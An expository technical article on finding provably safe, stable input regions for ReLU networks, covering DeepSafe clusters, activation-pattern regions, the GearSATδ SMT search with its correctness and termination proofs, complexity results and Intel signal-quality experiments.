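Suppose the data for the six-neuron example are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, labelled "good" where the output is at least 1. Repeated splitting can produce the good clusters {2}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9}. The points in {5, 6, 7} are 1, 0 and 1 away from the centre at 6, so the radius, which is the average distance, is 2/3. The cluster {8, 9} has its centre at 8.5 and a radius of 1/2. Both regions pass the check, but the safe interval from 5 to 9 could hold a region of radius 2.

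The check runs once for each wrong label, starting with the one that scores highest at the centre, because that label is the most likely to produce a counterexample. A region can therefore be safe against some labels and not others. For a network that reads traffic lights, a proof that it never mistakes green for red is useful even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

The first test used one of the ACAS Xu networks and about 2.7 million labelled inputs, which formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours for each:

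- Reluplex proved 18 of them safe against every wrong label.
- It proved nine more safe against some labels and timed out on the others.
- It timed out on every label for three.
- It found counterexamples in six.

These add up to 36, and the paper doesn't account for the other four. The network's developers considered a counterexample realistic only if the other aircraft's heading and the speeds of both aircraft matched those of nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. When Gopinath and colleagues fixed these three inputs and searched again, counterexamples remained in four of the six clusters. The developers accepted these as valid but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

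The 18 proofs cover smaller regions than the balls DeepSafe started from. DeepSafe formed the clusters using straight-line distance, which involves squares that Reluplex cannot handle, so it ran the check using the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs, with the same radius. The checked region is a diamond inside the ball, and with five inputs it fills only about 5% of the ball's volume.

Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest of 4,524 clusters on MNIST, and the method proved nothing safe. Reluplex found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of the clusters, and for every wrong label but one in the other two.

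### Regions from activation patterns

The shape of a cluster depends only on the data, not on how the network calculates its output. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) derived regions from the network itself. Each region contains all inputs that turn certain neurons on and certain others off.

If the pattern includes every neuron that feeds into any neuron it contains, the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, each sum z is linear in the inputs, so fixing the neuron as on adds the linear constraint z > 0, and fixing it as off adds z ≤ 0. The neuron then outputs z or 0, both of which are linear, so the sums in the next layer are also linear in the inputs.

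The search starts from one input with the desired output and then relaxes its pattern:

1. Record whether each neuron is on or off. Ask the solver whether every input with this pattern has the desired output.
2. If not, return the pattern together with the output requirement. The output is linear here, so the requirement is one more linear constraint and the region is safe by construction.
3. If so, free all neurons in the last hidden layer and check again. Continue with earlier layers until a check fails.
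4. Restore the layer that caused the failure. Free its neurons one at a time, and keep each one free if the check still succeeds.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden layers:

a = R(x₁ − x₂), b = R(x₁ + x₂)

c = R(0.5a − 0.2b), d = R(−0.5a + 0.1b)

The scores of the two labels are c − d and d − c, so the first label wins when their difference, 2(c − d), is above 0. At the input (1, −1), a and c are on and b and d are off. Freeing c and d doesn't change the region, because c is positive and d is 0 whenever a is positive and b is 0. Also freeing a, b or both breaks the property. The final region is all inputs with x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, an unbounded wedge that covers a quarter of the plane, more than any ball could cover.

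The number of checks is at most the number of layers plus the size of the largest layer. An MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons therefore needs at most 20 checks, although it has 2^100 complete patterns. The method produced 22 regions for this network, the largest of which contained 3,904 images from the data. Seven regions contained four or fewer.

For an ACAS Xu network, Gopinath and colleagues proposed patterns using less computation. They ran the network on 384,221 inputs, recorded which neurons in one layer were on, and trained a decision tree to predict the advice from these records. Each path through the tree gives a candidate pattern, which needs only one check if that check succeeds. A pattern in a later layer usually corresponds to many convex regions, one for each combination of states in the earlier layers. They obtained 3,600 convex regions from one pattern in the fifth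 layer and proved them all, in about a minute each on average. An unreported number of other patterns reached the 12-hour limit.

These regions can also speed up the check of a larger region. Reluplex alone failed to prove one ACAS Xu property within 12 hours. When Gopinath and colleagues used the patterns to divide the property into parts and checked the parts in parallel, the longest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

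The results are weaker for a designer, who needs a region with room around its centre. Finding a box of a given radius inside a known convex region takes only a linear program. Gopinath and colleagues used a similar program to fit the widest possible box into each of the 3,600 regions, and they list 20 of these boxes. As printed, 18 have zero width in at least one of the five inputs, so their stability radius is zero. This may be partly because the program limits each box to the range of the data points in its region.

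*Prophecy* (2025) continues this work, presenting a tool for inferring such properties and first experiments with models that process both images and text.

### When no region turns up

None of these methods distinguishes knobs from free inputs such as temperature, so a ball around a data point covers only a narrow band of the permitted temperatures.

The searches also depend on where they start. Suppose a designer needs a safe region of radius 1 in the six-neuron example. Any centre from 6 to 8 would work, and binary search from x = 7 would have found a radius of 2. But binary search from x = 2 finds a radius of only 2/3, the clusters give radii of 2/3 and 1/2, and the pattern at x = 5.5 gives the region from 5 to 6, whose radius is 1/2.

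Trying more starting points makes the program more likely to find a safe region if one exists, but it cannot show that none exists. No region of radius 2.5 is safe in this example, and proving that takes a search like GearSAT.

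## GearSAT, 2020: searching for a safe region with quantifier-free queries

GearSAT, an algorithm Brauße and colleagues published in 2020, searches for a safe region using only quantifier-free queries. For each query, the solver checks whether some values satisfy a formula that contains no "for all". Any solver that can do a region check can therefore run GearSAT. Brauße and colleagues knew of no earlier SMT-based algorithm for this kind of search. A variant of GearSAT is the core of SMLP, a tool Brauße and colleagues described in 2024.

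### The GEAR formula

GearSAT works on formulas of one particular shape:

∃p [ η(p) ∧ ∀q ( θ(p, q) → ∀x ψ(q, x) ) ]

Here ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". As before, p is the centre that the designer chooses, q is the setting that the device ends up with, and x stands for the free inputs. The Greek letters are quantifier-free formulas:

- η(p) limits the centre. In the six-neuron example it is 0 ≤ p ≤ 10.
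- θ(p, q) defines the region. It is true when q belongs to the region around p, which in the example means |p − q| ≤ r.
- ψ(q, x) is the requirement. For a network it has the form "if y is the network's output for q and x, then y ≥ T". Limits on the free inputs, such as a permitted range of temperatures, go into the "if" part.

The whole formula means that some permitted centre p has a region in which every setting q meets the requirement for all values of the free inputs. The formula also counts the output y and the values inside the network as variables in x.

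Brauße and colleagues call η and θ guards because they restrict the quantified variables. The only property they require of θ is reflexivity, meaning that θ(p, p) is always true, so every centre p belongs to its own region. The name GEAR comes from "reflexively guarded ∃∀", with E and A standing for the two quantifiers.

The guard η applies to the centre but not to the rest of the region. With r = 1, the region around p = 0.5 extends to −0.5, and the formula requires the network's output to reach T there too, even though the network may not have been trained on such inputs. *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2022) counts only the part of the region inside the permitted range. Adding the range of q to the "if" part of ψ has the same effect in the 2020 formula.

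GearSAT can use models other than ReLU networks, such as random forests or polynomials, as long as the solver can decide quantifier-free formulas about them. The knobs can be real numbers, integers such as clock ticks, or categories.

### Excluding one centre at a time

Brauße and colleagues start from the obvious algorithm, which uses the solver to find a centre, checks the region around it and, if the check fails, adds the constraint that p must not equal that centre. This algorithm is based on model-based quantifier instantiation, in which a solver tries values for the variables after "there is" and uses the ones that fail to constrain later attempts.

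Its answers are correct, since it discards only centres that have failed a check. It also finishes if the knobs can take only finitely many values, but it may not if they take real values. In the six-neuron example with T = 1 and r = 1, the solver might propose 2, then 2.1, 2.01, 2.001 and so on. The output at each of these centres is close to 3, which is above T, but the region of radius 1 around each one contains points where the output is 0. The solver could keep proposing centres on this narrow peak forever and never try 7, where the region is safe.

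### Excluding every centre that a counterexample spoils

A failed check rules out more than the centre it tested. For example, at p = 2, the solver might return the counterexample q = 3, where the output is 0. No safe region can contain 3, so the search can discard every centre within 1 of it, from 2 to 4.

GearSAT repeats the following steps:

1. It asks the solver for a centre p that satisfies η and all the lemmas learned so far, and for some x with f(p, x) ≥ T. If there is no such centre, GearSAT answers "unsat", meaning that no safe region exists.
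2. Otherwise it has a candidate c. It asks for a setting q in the region around c, and some x, with f(q, x) < T. If there are none, the region is safe and GearSAT returns c.
3. Otherwise it has a counterexample. Calling its setting d, GearSAT adds the lemma that θ(p, d) must be false, so that the region around the next centre cannot contain d. It then returns to step 1.

The lemma follows from the original formula. Replacing q with d in the "for all" part gives "if d is in the region around p, then f(d, x) ≥ T for all x". The solver has just found an x for which f(d, x) is below T, so this statement holds only if d is not in the region around p.

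The lemma adds little work for the solver because it contains the centre and some fixed numbers but no part of the network. Ordinary instantiation adds more, because a condition such as f(c − 1) ≥ 1 needs another copy of the network in the formula, with another pair of cases for every neuron. Each GearSAT query contains only one copy of the network, however many lemmas GearSAT has learned.

The lemmas do add cases of their own. With several knobs and a box-shaped region, a lemma requires at least one knob to differ from its value in d by more than r. The difference can be in either direction, so a lemma about five knobs has ten alternatives. After thousands of counterexamples, finding a centre that satisfies all the lemmas can itself become hard.

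The excluded centres need not form the same shape as the region. Most of the radii at Intel were 10% of the setting's value. With such a radius, a counterexample at 99 excludes the centres from 90 to 110, because the region around 90 reaches up to 99 and the region around 110 reaches down to 99. Here θ is not symmetric, since 99 is in the region around 110, but 110 is not in the region around 99, which ends at 108.9. GearSAT still works because it only needs θ to be reflexive.

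If r = 0, each region is a single point and a lemma excludes only the candidate that failed. GearSAT then takes the same steps as the obvious algorithm.

### Why both answers are correct

Any centre c that GearSAT returns meets both requirements of the GEAR formula. First, c is permitted, because the candidate query included η. Second, no setting in the region around c gives an output below T for any x, because the counterexample query had no solution.

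The proof for "unsat" is by contradiction. Suppose GearSAT answers "unsat" although some centre p* has a safe region. Then p* satisfies every part of the last candidate query:

- It satisfies η, since it is a solution of the GEAR formula.
- Its own output is at least T for all x. This is where the proof uses reflexivity: p* belongs to its own region, and the whole region is safe.
- It satisfies every lemma. A lemma excludes p* only if the region around p* contains some counterexample d, but the output at d falls below T for some x, and a safe region contains no such point.

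The solver should therefore have found p* or some other candidate, which contradicts the answer "unsat".

Without reflexivity, the algorithm could give a wrong answer. For example, a faulty controller might always add exactly 3 to the chosen setting, so that θ(p, q) means q = p + 3. If the designer may choose any p from 3 to 4, the settings that reach the device lie between 6 and 7, where the example network's output is 2. This is above the threshold T = 1, so every permitted choice works. But the output at p itself is 0 for every p from 3 to 4, so the first candidate query has no solution and GearSAT returns "unsat".

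GearSAT would not need reflexivity if it didn't require a good output at the centre. The lemmas alone would still guarantee correct answers, but the solver would waste time on centres that obviously fail.

### How a tolerance makes the search end

Excluding an interval instead of a point makes an endless search less likely but does not prevent it. In the example with T = 1 and r = 1, suppose the solver proposes 5 and finds the counterexample 4 at the left edge of the region. The lemma excludes the centres from 3 to 5. The solver could then propose 5.5, find the counterexample 4.5 and exclude everything up to 5.5. It could continue with 5.75, 5.875 and so on, approaching 6, the first centre that works, without reaching it.

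To stop this, the δ version of the algorithm, GearSATδ, makes every lemma slightly stronger. The designer chooses a small positive number δ, and after a counterexample d the next centre must satisfy

‖p − d‖ > r + δ

where the double bars denote distance. The counterexample query still uses the radius r. With δ = 0.1, the counterexample 4 now excludes every centre up to 5.1, and the solver can propose at most ten centres between 5 and 6.

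The proof that GearSATδ always finishes rests on the distance between candidates. Let c be a candidate that failed, d its counterexample and c′ any later candidate. Since d was in the region around c, the distance between c and d is at most r. The lemma puts c′ more than r + δ away from d. By the triangle inequality,

‖c′ − c‖ ≥ ‖c′ − d‖ − ‖c − d‖ > (r + δ) − r = δ

Any two candidates are therefore more than δ apart. If η limits the centres to a bounded set, that set can contain only finitely many points this far apart, so the search must end.

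A maximum is easy to calculate when the permitted centres form a box. Suppose there are n knobs and each has a range of length L. Cut each range into pieces of length δ, starting at its lower end. This produces at most ⌊L/δ⌋ + 1 pieces per knob, where ⌊L/δ⌋ is L/δ rounded down, and divides the box into at most

(⌊L/δ⌋ + 1)^n

cells. If each cell includes its lower edges but not its upper ones, two points in the same cell differ by less than δ in every knob. Each cell can therefore contain only one candidate.

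For five knobs with ranges of length 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 101^5, or about 10^10 candidates. At one second per candidate, a search that reached this limit would take more than 300 years. With δ = 0.1, the limit falls to 11^5 = 161,051. These are worst cases, and a search may need only a few candidates.

The radius r does not appear in the limit, although a larger radius makes every lemma exclude more centres, because a counterexample can lie at the edge of a region. It then excludes many centres on its own side of the candidate, most of which the solver may already have excluded, but only those within δ of the candidate on the other side. With one knob, the excluded block is always 2(r + δ) wide, so a counterexample closer to the candidate moves the block toward the other side, where it may exclude more new centres.

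The 2020 theorem assumes a fixed radius, but most radii at Intel were proportional to the setting. The version that Brauße and colleagues published in 2022 also covers proportional radii. It requires the new centre to be more than δ away from every centre whose region contains d. The failed candidate is one of those centres, so the new one must be more than δ away from it, and the rest of the proof is the same. In the 10% example, the regions that contain a counterexample at 99 have centres from 90 to 110, so with δ = 1 the lemma excludes centres from 89 to 111.

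The proof of termination also depends on the solver answering every quantifier-free query, and each query can take exponential time.

### What δ-unsat means

The stronger lemmas can exclude the centre of a safe region of radius r, so when GearSATδ runs out of candidates, it returns "δ-unsat" instead of "unsat". This means that no region of radius r + δ is safe. The proof is the same as before, with r + δ in place of r. If a region of that radius were safe, its centre would satisfy every lemma, and the solver would have found another candidate.

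A centre that GearSATδ returns is always safe for the full radius r, since the check itself has no tolerance. Which answer it gives depends on the largest safe region:

- If some permitted centre has a safe region of radius r + δ, GearSATδ must return a centre, though possibly a different one.
- If no region of radius r is safe, it must answer δ-unsat.
- If a region of radius r is safe but none of radius r + δ is, either answer is allowed.

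Brauße and colleagues adapted this idea from δ-decision procedures, which allow a similar tolerance when deciding formulas about real numbers. The tolerance was acceptable in their application because losing a region with a counterexample just beyond its edge matters little.

### Two searches in the example

Let r = 1 and δ = 0.1. The solver can return any values that satisfy a query, so the following is one possible search for T = 1.

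| Candidate | Region | Counterexample | Output there | Centres excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 5 | 4 to 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 to 5.6 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | none | | |

The first two counterexamples exclude every centre on the narrow peak. The third excludes the foot of the wide hill. The solver then proposes 7, and the output is 2 throughout the region around it. GearSATδ returns 7 after eight solver calls, two for each candidate.

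The solver could have picked worse points on the hill, such as 8.5, whose region reaches 9.5, where the output is only 0.5. It still could not have returned δ-unsat, because the safe interval from 5 to 9 has room for a region of radius 1.1, and the lemmas can never exclude the centre of such a region.

With T = 2, the output is high enough only from 5/3 to 7/3 and from 6 to 8. The second interval is exactly 2 wide, so 7 is the only centre that works. This search misses it:

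| Candidate | Region | Counterexample | Output there | Centres excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.9 to 4.1 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 to 2.1 |
| 6.5 | 5.5 to 7.5 | 5.9 | 1.9 | 4.8 to 7 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 to 8.5 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 7 to 9.2 |

The third counterexample excludes the only solution, 7, because 7 is exactly 1.1 away from 5.9 and the lemma requires a distance of more than 1.1. After the fourth counterexample, no centre with an output of at least 2 is left, so GearSATδ returns δ-unsat. This is correct because no region of radius 1.1 is safe. If the solver had proposed 7 in the third step, GearSATδ would have returned 7, which would also have been correct.

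A smaller δ does not remove the ambiguity here. The safe interval is only just large enough to contain the region, so δ-unsat remains a permitted answer for every positive δ. A designer who can accept a slightly smaller region can run the search with r = 0.9 and δ = 0.1. GearSATδ must then return a centre, because the region of radius 1 around 7 is safe.

### Two details in the printed algorithms

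Anyone implementing GearSAT from the papers needs to be careful in two places. The first is the candidate query in the 2020 paper, where the solver looks for values that satisfy η, the lemmas and ψ. Here ψ is the implication "if y is the network's output, then y ≥ T", which is true whenever y is not the network's output. The solver can therefore choose p = 3.5, where the output is 0, and set y to −7, which makes 3.5 a candidate.

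The query should assert that y is the network's output and that y ≥ T, as the 2022 pseudocode does. It must also assert any limits on the free inputs, for the same reason. The counterexample query doesn't have this problem, because the negation of "if A, then B" is "A and not B". It already asserts that y is the network's output and that y < T.

Using the implication as written does not produce wrong answers, because each bad candidate fails its check. The search also still terminates, since the termination proof uses only the lemmas. But it can take much longer. If T = 4 in the example, which is more than the network can produce, the correct query has no solution and the search ends after one call. With the implication, the search continues until the lemmas cover the whole range from 0 to 10. Each lemma covers a width of at most 2.2, so this takes at least five counterexamples.

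The difference grows quickly with the number of knobs. For five knobs with ranges of length 1, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, each lemma excludes a box with sides of 0.12, so covering all the centres takes more than 40,000 lemmas (1/0.12^5 ≈ 40,188). With the correct query, the lemmas only need to cover the centres whose own output is high enough for at least one x.

The software probably used the correct query, because many of the 2020 proofs that a threshold could not be reached needed no counterexamples. This can happen only if the first candidate query has no solution, but the literal implication always has one if η permits any centre.

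The other detail, in the 2022 pseudocode, can produce a wrong answer. The pseudocode stores the lemmas in the same formula as the network and uses this formula in both queries. This is correct for the candidate query, but in the counterexample query it limits the search for bad points to those that could still be centres. A point that has been ruled out as a centre can still lie inside the region around another centre, so the solver can miss a bad point there.

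In the example with T = 1, r = 1 and δ = 0.1, suppose the solver has found the counterexample 4.5, which excludes centres from 3.4 to 5.6. It then proposes 5.7, whose region runs from 4.7 to 6.7. The output is too low between 4.7 and 5, with f(4.7) only 0.7, but the counterexample query as printed ignores these points because they lie in the excluded range. Between 5.6 and 6.7 the output is above 1.6, so the query has no solution and the algorithm wrongly accepts 5.7 as the centre of a safe region.

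Leaving the lemmas out of the counterexample query, as the 2020 version does, fixes this flaw. The solver then finds a point such as 4.8, and the search continues. The 2022 paper's correctness proof relies on the 2020 results, which are about the version without the flaw. The error is in the printed text and may not be in the software.

### Free inputs

When the network has free inputs, a counterexample consists of a setting and a value for each free input. Suppose the example network gets a second input t, a temperature anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, and its output becomes f(p + t). With T = 1 and r = 1, the chosen setting can be off by 1 and the temperature can shift the input to f by another 0.5, so the range of usable centres shrinks from 6–8 to 6.5–7.5.

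Suppose the solver proposes p = 6 with t = 0, where the output is 2. The counterexample query might return the setting 5.2 and the temperature −0.4, because f(4.8) = 0.8. With δ = 0.1, the lemma excludes the centres from 4.1 to 6.3. The lemma does not include the temperature, because no region may contain a setting that fails at even one permitted temperature.

The candidate query requires a good output at only one temperature. Some centres satisfy it but fail at other temperatures, and the counterexample query has to find those failures. Requiring a good output at every temperature would filter candidates better, but it would put a "for all" quantifier back into the query.

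Brauße and colleagues also show how to turn free inputs into knobs. They give each free input a centre, as they do for a knob, but leave the input out of θ. The region around any centre then covers every value of that input, whatever value the centre has for it. The new formula has the same solutions as the old one, and θ is still reflexive. The program can therefore treat all inputs alike, as it did in their experiments.

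The free inputs do not increase the maximum number of candidates. The lemmas keep candidates apart only in the real knobs, so n in the formula is the number of real knobs. A network with two knobs and 20 free inputs has the same limit as one with two knobs and no free inputs, but the free inputs are likely to make each query harder.

### Finding several regions

A designer may want more than one safe region, for example to compare their cost or to find a setting that suits several devices. The simplest method is to rerun GearSATδ with an added constraint that the new centre differ from those already found. In the example with T = 1 and r = 1, GearSATδ could then return the centres 7, 7.01, 7.001 and so on, whose regions overlap almost completely.

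To avoid this, Brauße and colleagues require each new centre to be more than 2r from all earlier ones, so that the boxes of radius r around them cannot overlap. The program keeps all the lemmas from earlier searches, because a point whose output is too low rules out every region that contains it, in any search. If r is positive and the range is bounded, the list is finite, because only finitely many separate boxes fit in the range.

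The order of discovery affects how many regions the program finds. Let r = 0.5 and T = 1, so the usable centres on the wide hill run from 5.5 to 8.5. If the solver finds 5.5 first, it could then find 6.6 and 7.7, for a total of three regions. If it finds 6.4 and then 8, no other centre on the hill is far enough from both, so the total is two. With δ = 0.1, it must also find a region on the narrow peak, because the peak has room for a radius of 0.6.

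The final δ-unsat therefore means only that no other safe region of radius r + δ has a centre more than 2r away from all the centres on the list. Large parts of the safe set may lie outside the listed regions. In the second case above, the regions run from 5.9 to 6.9 and from 7.5 to 8.5, so they cover only half of the safe interval from 5 to 9.

The designer can also repeat the search with a higher threshold. If GearSATδ finds a region for T = 0.8, the designer can try T = 0.85. The old counterexamples remain valid because an output below 0.8 is also below 0.85.

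### How hard the search is in the worst case

When θ is a box and all the numbers are rational, the theorem in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* puts the region search in Σ₂ᴾ, a class in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) uses the same theorem to place other properties of piecewise linear networks in the hierarchy.

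The search is also at least as hard as the region check, because the two problems are the same when η permits only one centre. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether a region is safe is complete for coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has a short proof. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves this for several versions of the check, including whether a classifier's label stays the same in a box around a given point. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that choosing a convenient region does not help in general, since the check remains coNP-hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output, for any fixed threshold and any fixed region that has an interior.

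At the other extreme, when r = 0 and there are no free inputs, the search only has to find one input whose output is at least T, which is NP-hard. The general search is therefore both NP-hard and coNP-hard, so it belongs to neither NP nor coNP unless the two classes are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

No published proof appears to settle whether the search is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᴾ, though there are such proofs for related problems. For example, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) proves that finding weights that make a ReLU network robust at a given input is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. The unknowns in that problem are the network's weights, whereas the region search keeps the weights fixed and looks for the centre.

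For searches with free inputs, however, a proof is not difficult to sketch. A standard Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem asks whether one can choose true or false for some variables so that a formula holds for all values of the others. The formula is a list of N alternatives of the form "a and b and c", at least one of which must be true. Each alternative becomes a neuron

R(a + b + c − 2)

which outputs 1 if all three terms are true and 0 otherwise. The variables to be chosen become knobs with r = 0, the others become free inputs between 0 and 1, and the threshold for the sum of the neurons is T = 1.

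As in the 3-SAT proof, the inputs can take fractional values between 0 and 1. The network therefore adds N times the distance to the nearest whole number for each free input, and subtracts the same amount for each knob. For an input v, this distance is v − R(2v − 1). Rounding an input changes the sum of the N neurons by at most N times the distance, so the extra terms compensate for the change. If a knob setting works for all free inputs of 0 or 1, it also works for fractional ones, and if a fractional knob setting works, so does the rounded one. A safe setting therefore exists exactly when the answer to the original question is "yes", and the search is Σ₂ᴾ-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

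## The 2020 test on Intel signal-quality data

Brauße and colleagues tested GearSATδ on ten datasets from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab. Five describe transmitters and five describe the matching receivers, on channels to a peripheral device. The output measures signal quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

### The set-up

Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2020) published the datasets online. Each dataset covers two channels of eight bytes each, and the team ran a separate search for each of the 16 channel-byte pairs. Case 0:3, for example, is channel 0, byte 3. Besides the channel and byte, a network has five to eight inputs. One is an integer count of clock ticks, and the others are real numbers scaled from 0 to 1.

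The networks are small, with 14 neurons in the first hidden layer and 7 in the second, but these 21 neurons still have about two million on/off combinations. Brauße and colleagues argue that circuit design rarely needs more than 5 to 20 inputs, because engineers first select the few features that matter. In related work on signal quality, 10 of 10,000 available features were enough for one good model, and 30 were enough for another.

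The paper doesn't specify whether the 10% stability radius for real-valued settings applies to the scaled values. If it does, a setting at the bottom of its range has a radius of 0, so the proof doesn't cover any error in that setting.

The possible thresholds ran from 0.7 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. If the program found no safe region, it lowered the threshold by one step and tried again. Once it found one, it went on to collect up to 100. Z3 solved all the queries. The program also discarded any region containing a training sample whose measured output was below the threshold, even if the network's output there was high enough.

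### What the searches found

The published results cover two of the five transmitter–receiver pairs, labelled s2 and h1, which the team considered representative. The table below totals the results for the 16 cases in each dataset, with times for successful searches only.

| Dataset | Cases reaching 0.9 | Only 0.85 | Only 0.8 | Regions found | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 receiver | 5 | 7 | 4 | 1,306 | 4.3 hours |
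| s2 transmitter | 14 | 2 | 0 | 1,471 | 0.6 hours |
| h1 receiver | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1,600 | 25.9 hours |
| h1 transmitter | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1,463 | 7.2 hours |

Transmitters were easier than receivers, with 29 of 32 transmitter cases reaching 0.9 compared with 15 of 32 receiver cases. Individual cases varied much more than one would expect from these totals.

| Dataset | Case | Threshold | Regions | Counterexamples | Seconds |
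|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s2 receiver | 0:0 | 0.9 | 100 | 54 | 319 |
| s2 receiver | 0:2 | 0.9 | 29 | 2,867 | 3,034 |
| s2 receiver | 1:1 | 0.8 | 1 | 188 | 265 |
| s2 receiver | 1:3 | 0.8 | 100 | 3,449 | 1,329 |
| s2 transmitter | 0:6 | 0.9 | 20 | 110 | 42 |
| h1 receiver | 0:0 | 0.9 | 100 | 1,584 | 26,377 |
| h1 receiver | 0:7 | 0.8 | 100 | 44 | 2,854 |
| h1 transmitter | 1:6 | 0.9 | 100 | 42 | 376 |

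The slowest case took more than seven hours, or about four and a half minutes for each of its 100 regions.

The number of counterexamples doesn't predict the running time well. Each safe region takes two solver calls and each counterexample up to two, so case 1:3 of the s2 receiver needed about 7,100 calls and case 0:7 of the h1 receiver fewer than 300. The h1 case still took twice as long, because its calls averaged about 10 seconds instead of 0.2. Both networks have hidden layers of the same size, and the paper doesn't explain the difference in time per call.

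Each case took between 233 and 11,211 calls, including the attempts at the next higher threshold. That is far fewer than the worst case for GearSATδ, which is about 10^10 candidates for five knobs and δ = 0.01. The paper doesn't give the δ used in the experiments, so an exact comparison is impossible, but the searches clearly ended long before filling the space with candidates.

The engineers also wanted settings that they could reuse for several bytes. On channel 0 of the s2 receiver, 77 of the 100 regions for byte 1 were also safe for byte 0, but only 20 of the 100 regions for byte 0 were safe for byte 1. Only five of the regions found for the other seven bytes were safe for byte 2, the fewest for any byte. The counts for channel 1 may be unreliable, because they include 60 regions for byte 5 that are also safe for byte 4, while the main results list only 35 regions for byte 5.

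### A margin at the centre

For the experiments, Brauße and colleagues added a heuristic to GearSATδ. The centre of a candidate region had to score at least 0.05 above the threshold, so a search with T = 0.85 tried only centres that scored 0.9 or more. They don't explain why, but the output can fall slightly around such a centre and still stay above the threshold, so fewer candidates should fail.

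The heuristic can't make the search accept an unsafe region, because it leaves the region check unchanged, but it can make the search miss a safe one. In the six-neuron example with r = 1, δ = 0.1 and T = 1.9, the region around 7 is safe because the output is 2 throughout. With a margin of 0.2, the output at the centre would have to be at least 2.1, which happens only on the narrow peak. No point there has a safe region around it, so the search would end with δ-unsat. This would prove only that no region of radius 1.1 has an output of at least 2.1 everywhere. The heuristic makes the search more likely to miss plateaus, which are otherwise ideal for stability.

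The same problem weakens the upper bounds for the Intel data. In case 1:4 of the s2 receiver, the program found regions at 0.85 and none at 0.9. The failed search considered only centres that scored at least 0.95, so it rules out regions at 0.95 but not at 0.9. For example, there could still be a region whose centre scores 0.93 and in which the network's output never falls below 0.9. In general, a failed search one step above the reported threshold proves only that no region exists two steps above it.

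The team didn't try 0.95 for the 44 cases that reached 0.9. The centre would have had to score 1, the top of the scale, so a failed search would have proved nothing useful. The highest threshold any case could reach was therefore 0.9, whatever its network. The thresholds in the results are values that the program reached, and some cases may allow higher ones.

The other 20 searches failed for one of two reasons. In 15 of them, the network's output wasn't high enough at any permitted centre, which the solver established without needing a counterexample, so stability played no part. In the remaining five, suitable centres existed, but the regions around them contained points with low outputs. Case 1:3 of the s2 receiver took 2,056 counterexamples and 16 minutes to settle.

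### The same problems as single formulas

The general solvers Z3 4.8.8 and CVC4 1.7 failed on the quantified formulas for these problems, even though Z3 has several advanced procedures for eliminating quantifiers. GearSATδ also used Z3, so a faster solver can't explain its success.

Brauße and colleagues believe the main reason is the lemmas, which GearSATδ builds from the condition |p − q| ≤ r. A general solver treats that condition as just another constraint in a large formula. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A direct test would be to run the simpler algorithm, which excludes one centre at a time, on the same data and see whether it fails too.

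The solvers were also given slightly different problems. Z3 and CVC4 had to solve the quantified formula exactly, while GearSATδ may return δ-unsat when a safe region only just fits. This difference could matter for thresholds that no region can meet, but not for the many cases where regions exist and Z3 and CVC4 still failed to find one. The paper doesn't give the time limit for Z3 and CVC4.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this test with newer solvers. In their 2024 paper on SMLP, Brauße and colleagues mention cvc5 (the successor to CVC4), Yices, MathSAT and ksmt, but only as alternative solvers for the quantifier-free queries. One of the quantified formulas is online with the datasets, so a new test would be easy to start.

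### Measuring the real device

The laboratory check covered the h1 pair. It tested 100 random settings per region, for a total of 306,300 measurements. The output still met the threshold in 49% of the receiver regions and 76% of the transmitter regions. Intel's engineers had already described the receiver as much harder to analyse and configure safely.

Z3 had proved all these regions safe for the network, so the failures come from differences between the network and the device, and perhaps from some noise in the measurements. The paper doesn't report how many samples failed in a typical bad region, or by how much. A region counts as a failure whether it has one output of 0.89 or fifty outputs of 0.4.

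One likely cause is a lack of data. In the SMLP paper, Brauße and colleagues note that few training points may lie in the region the search finds, so the network is likely to be inaccurate there. As a rough example, a scaled setting of 0.5 with a radius of 10% covers a tenth of its range. With five such settings, the region fills only 1/100,000 of the space, so of 100,000 evenly spread samples, only one would fall inside it on average. Comparing regions with the training data can't catch many errors, because a region without samples passes automatically.

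The search probably makes this worse. It selects regions where the network's output is high, including regions where the network overestimates the true value. A network that is accurate on average can therefore be much less accurate in the selected regions.

### What 100 clean samples can show

The regions that passed are not proved safe for the device. If a fraction s of a region is bad, the chance that 100 independent random samples all miss the bad part is

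(1 − s)^100

If 3% of the region is bad, the chance that 100 random samples all miss the bad part is just under 5%. After 100 clean samples, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that less than 3% of the region is bad. The same 100 samples would miss a bad part covering 0.1% of the region about 90% of the time.

When there are several settings, three per cent of the region can cover a wide range of each one. Suppose there are five settings, and the output is too low in a box in one corner that is half as wide as the region in every direction. This box takes up (1/2)^5 of the volume, or about 3%, so 100 samples have a 4% chance of missing it. If the box is only a quarter as wide as the region, the chance of missing it is 91%.

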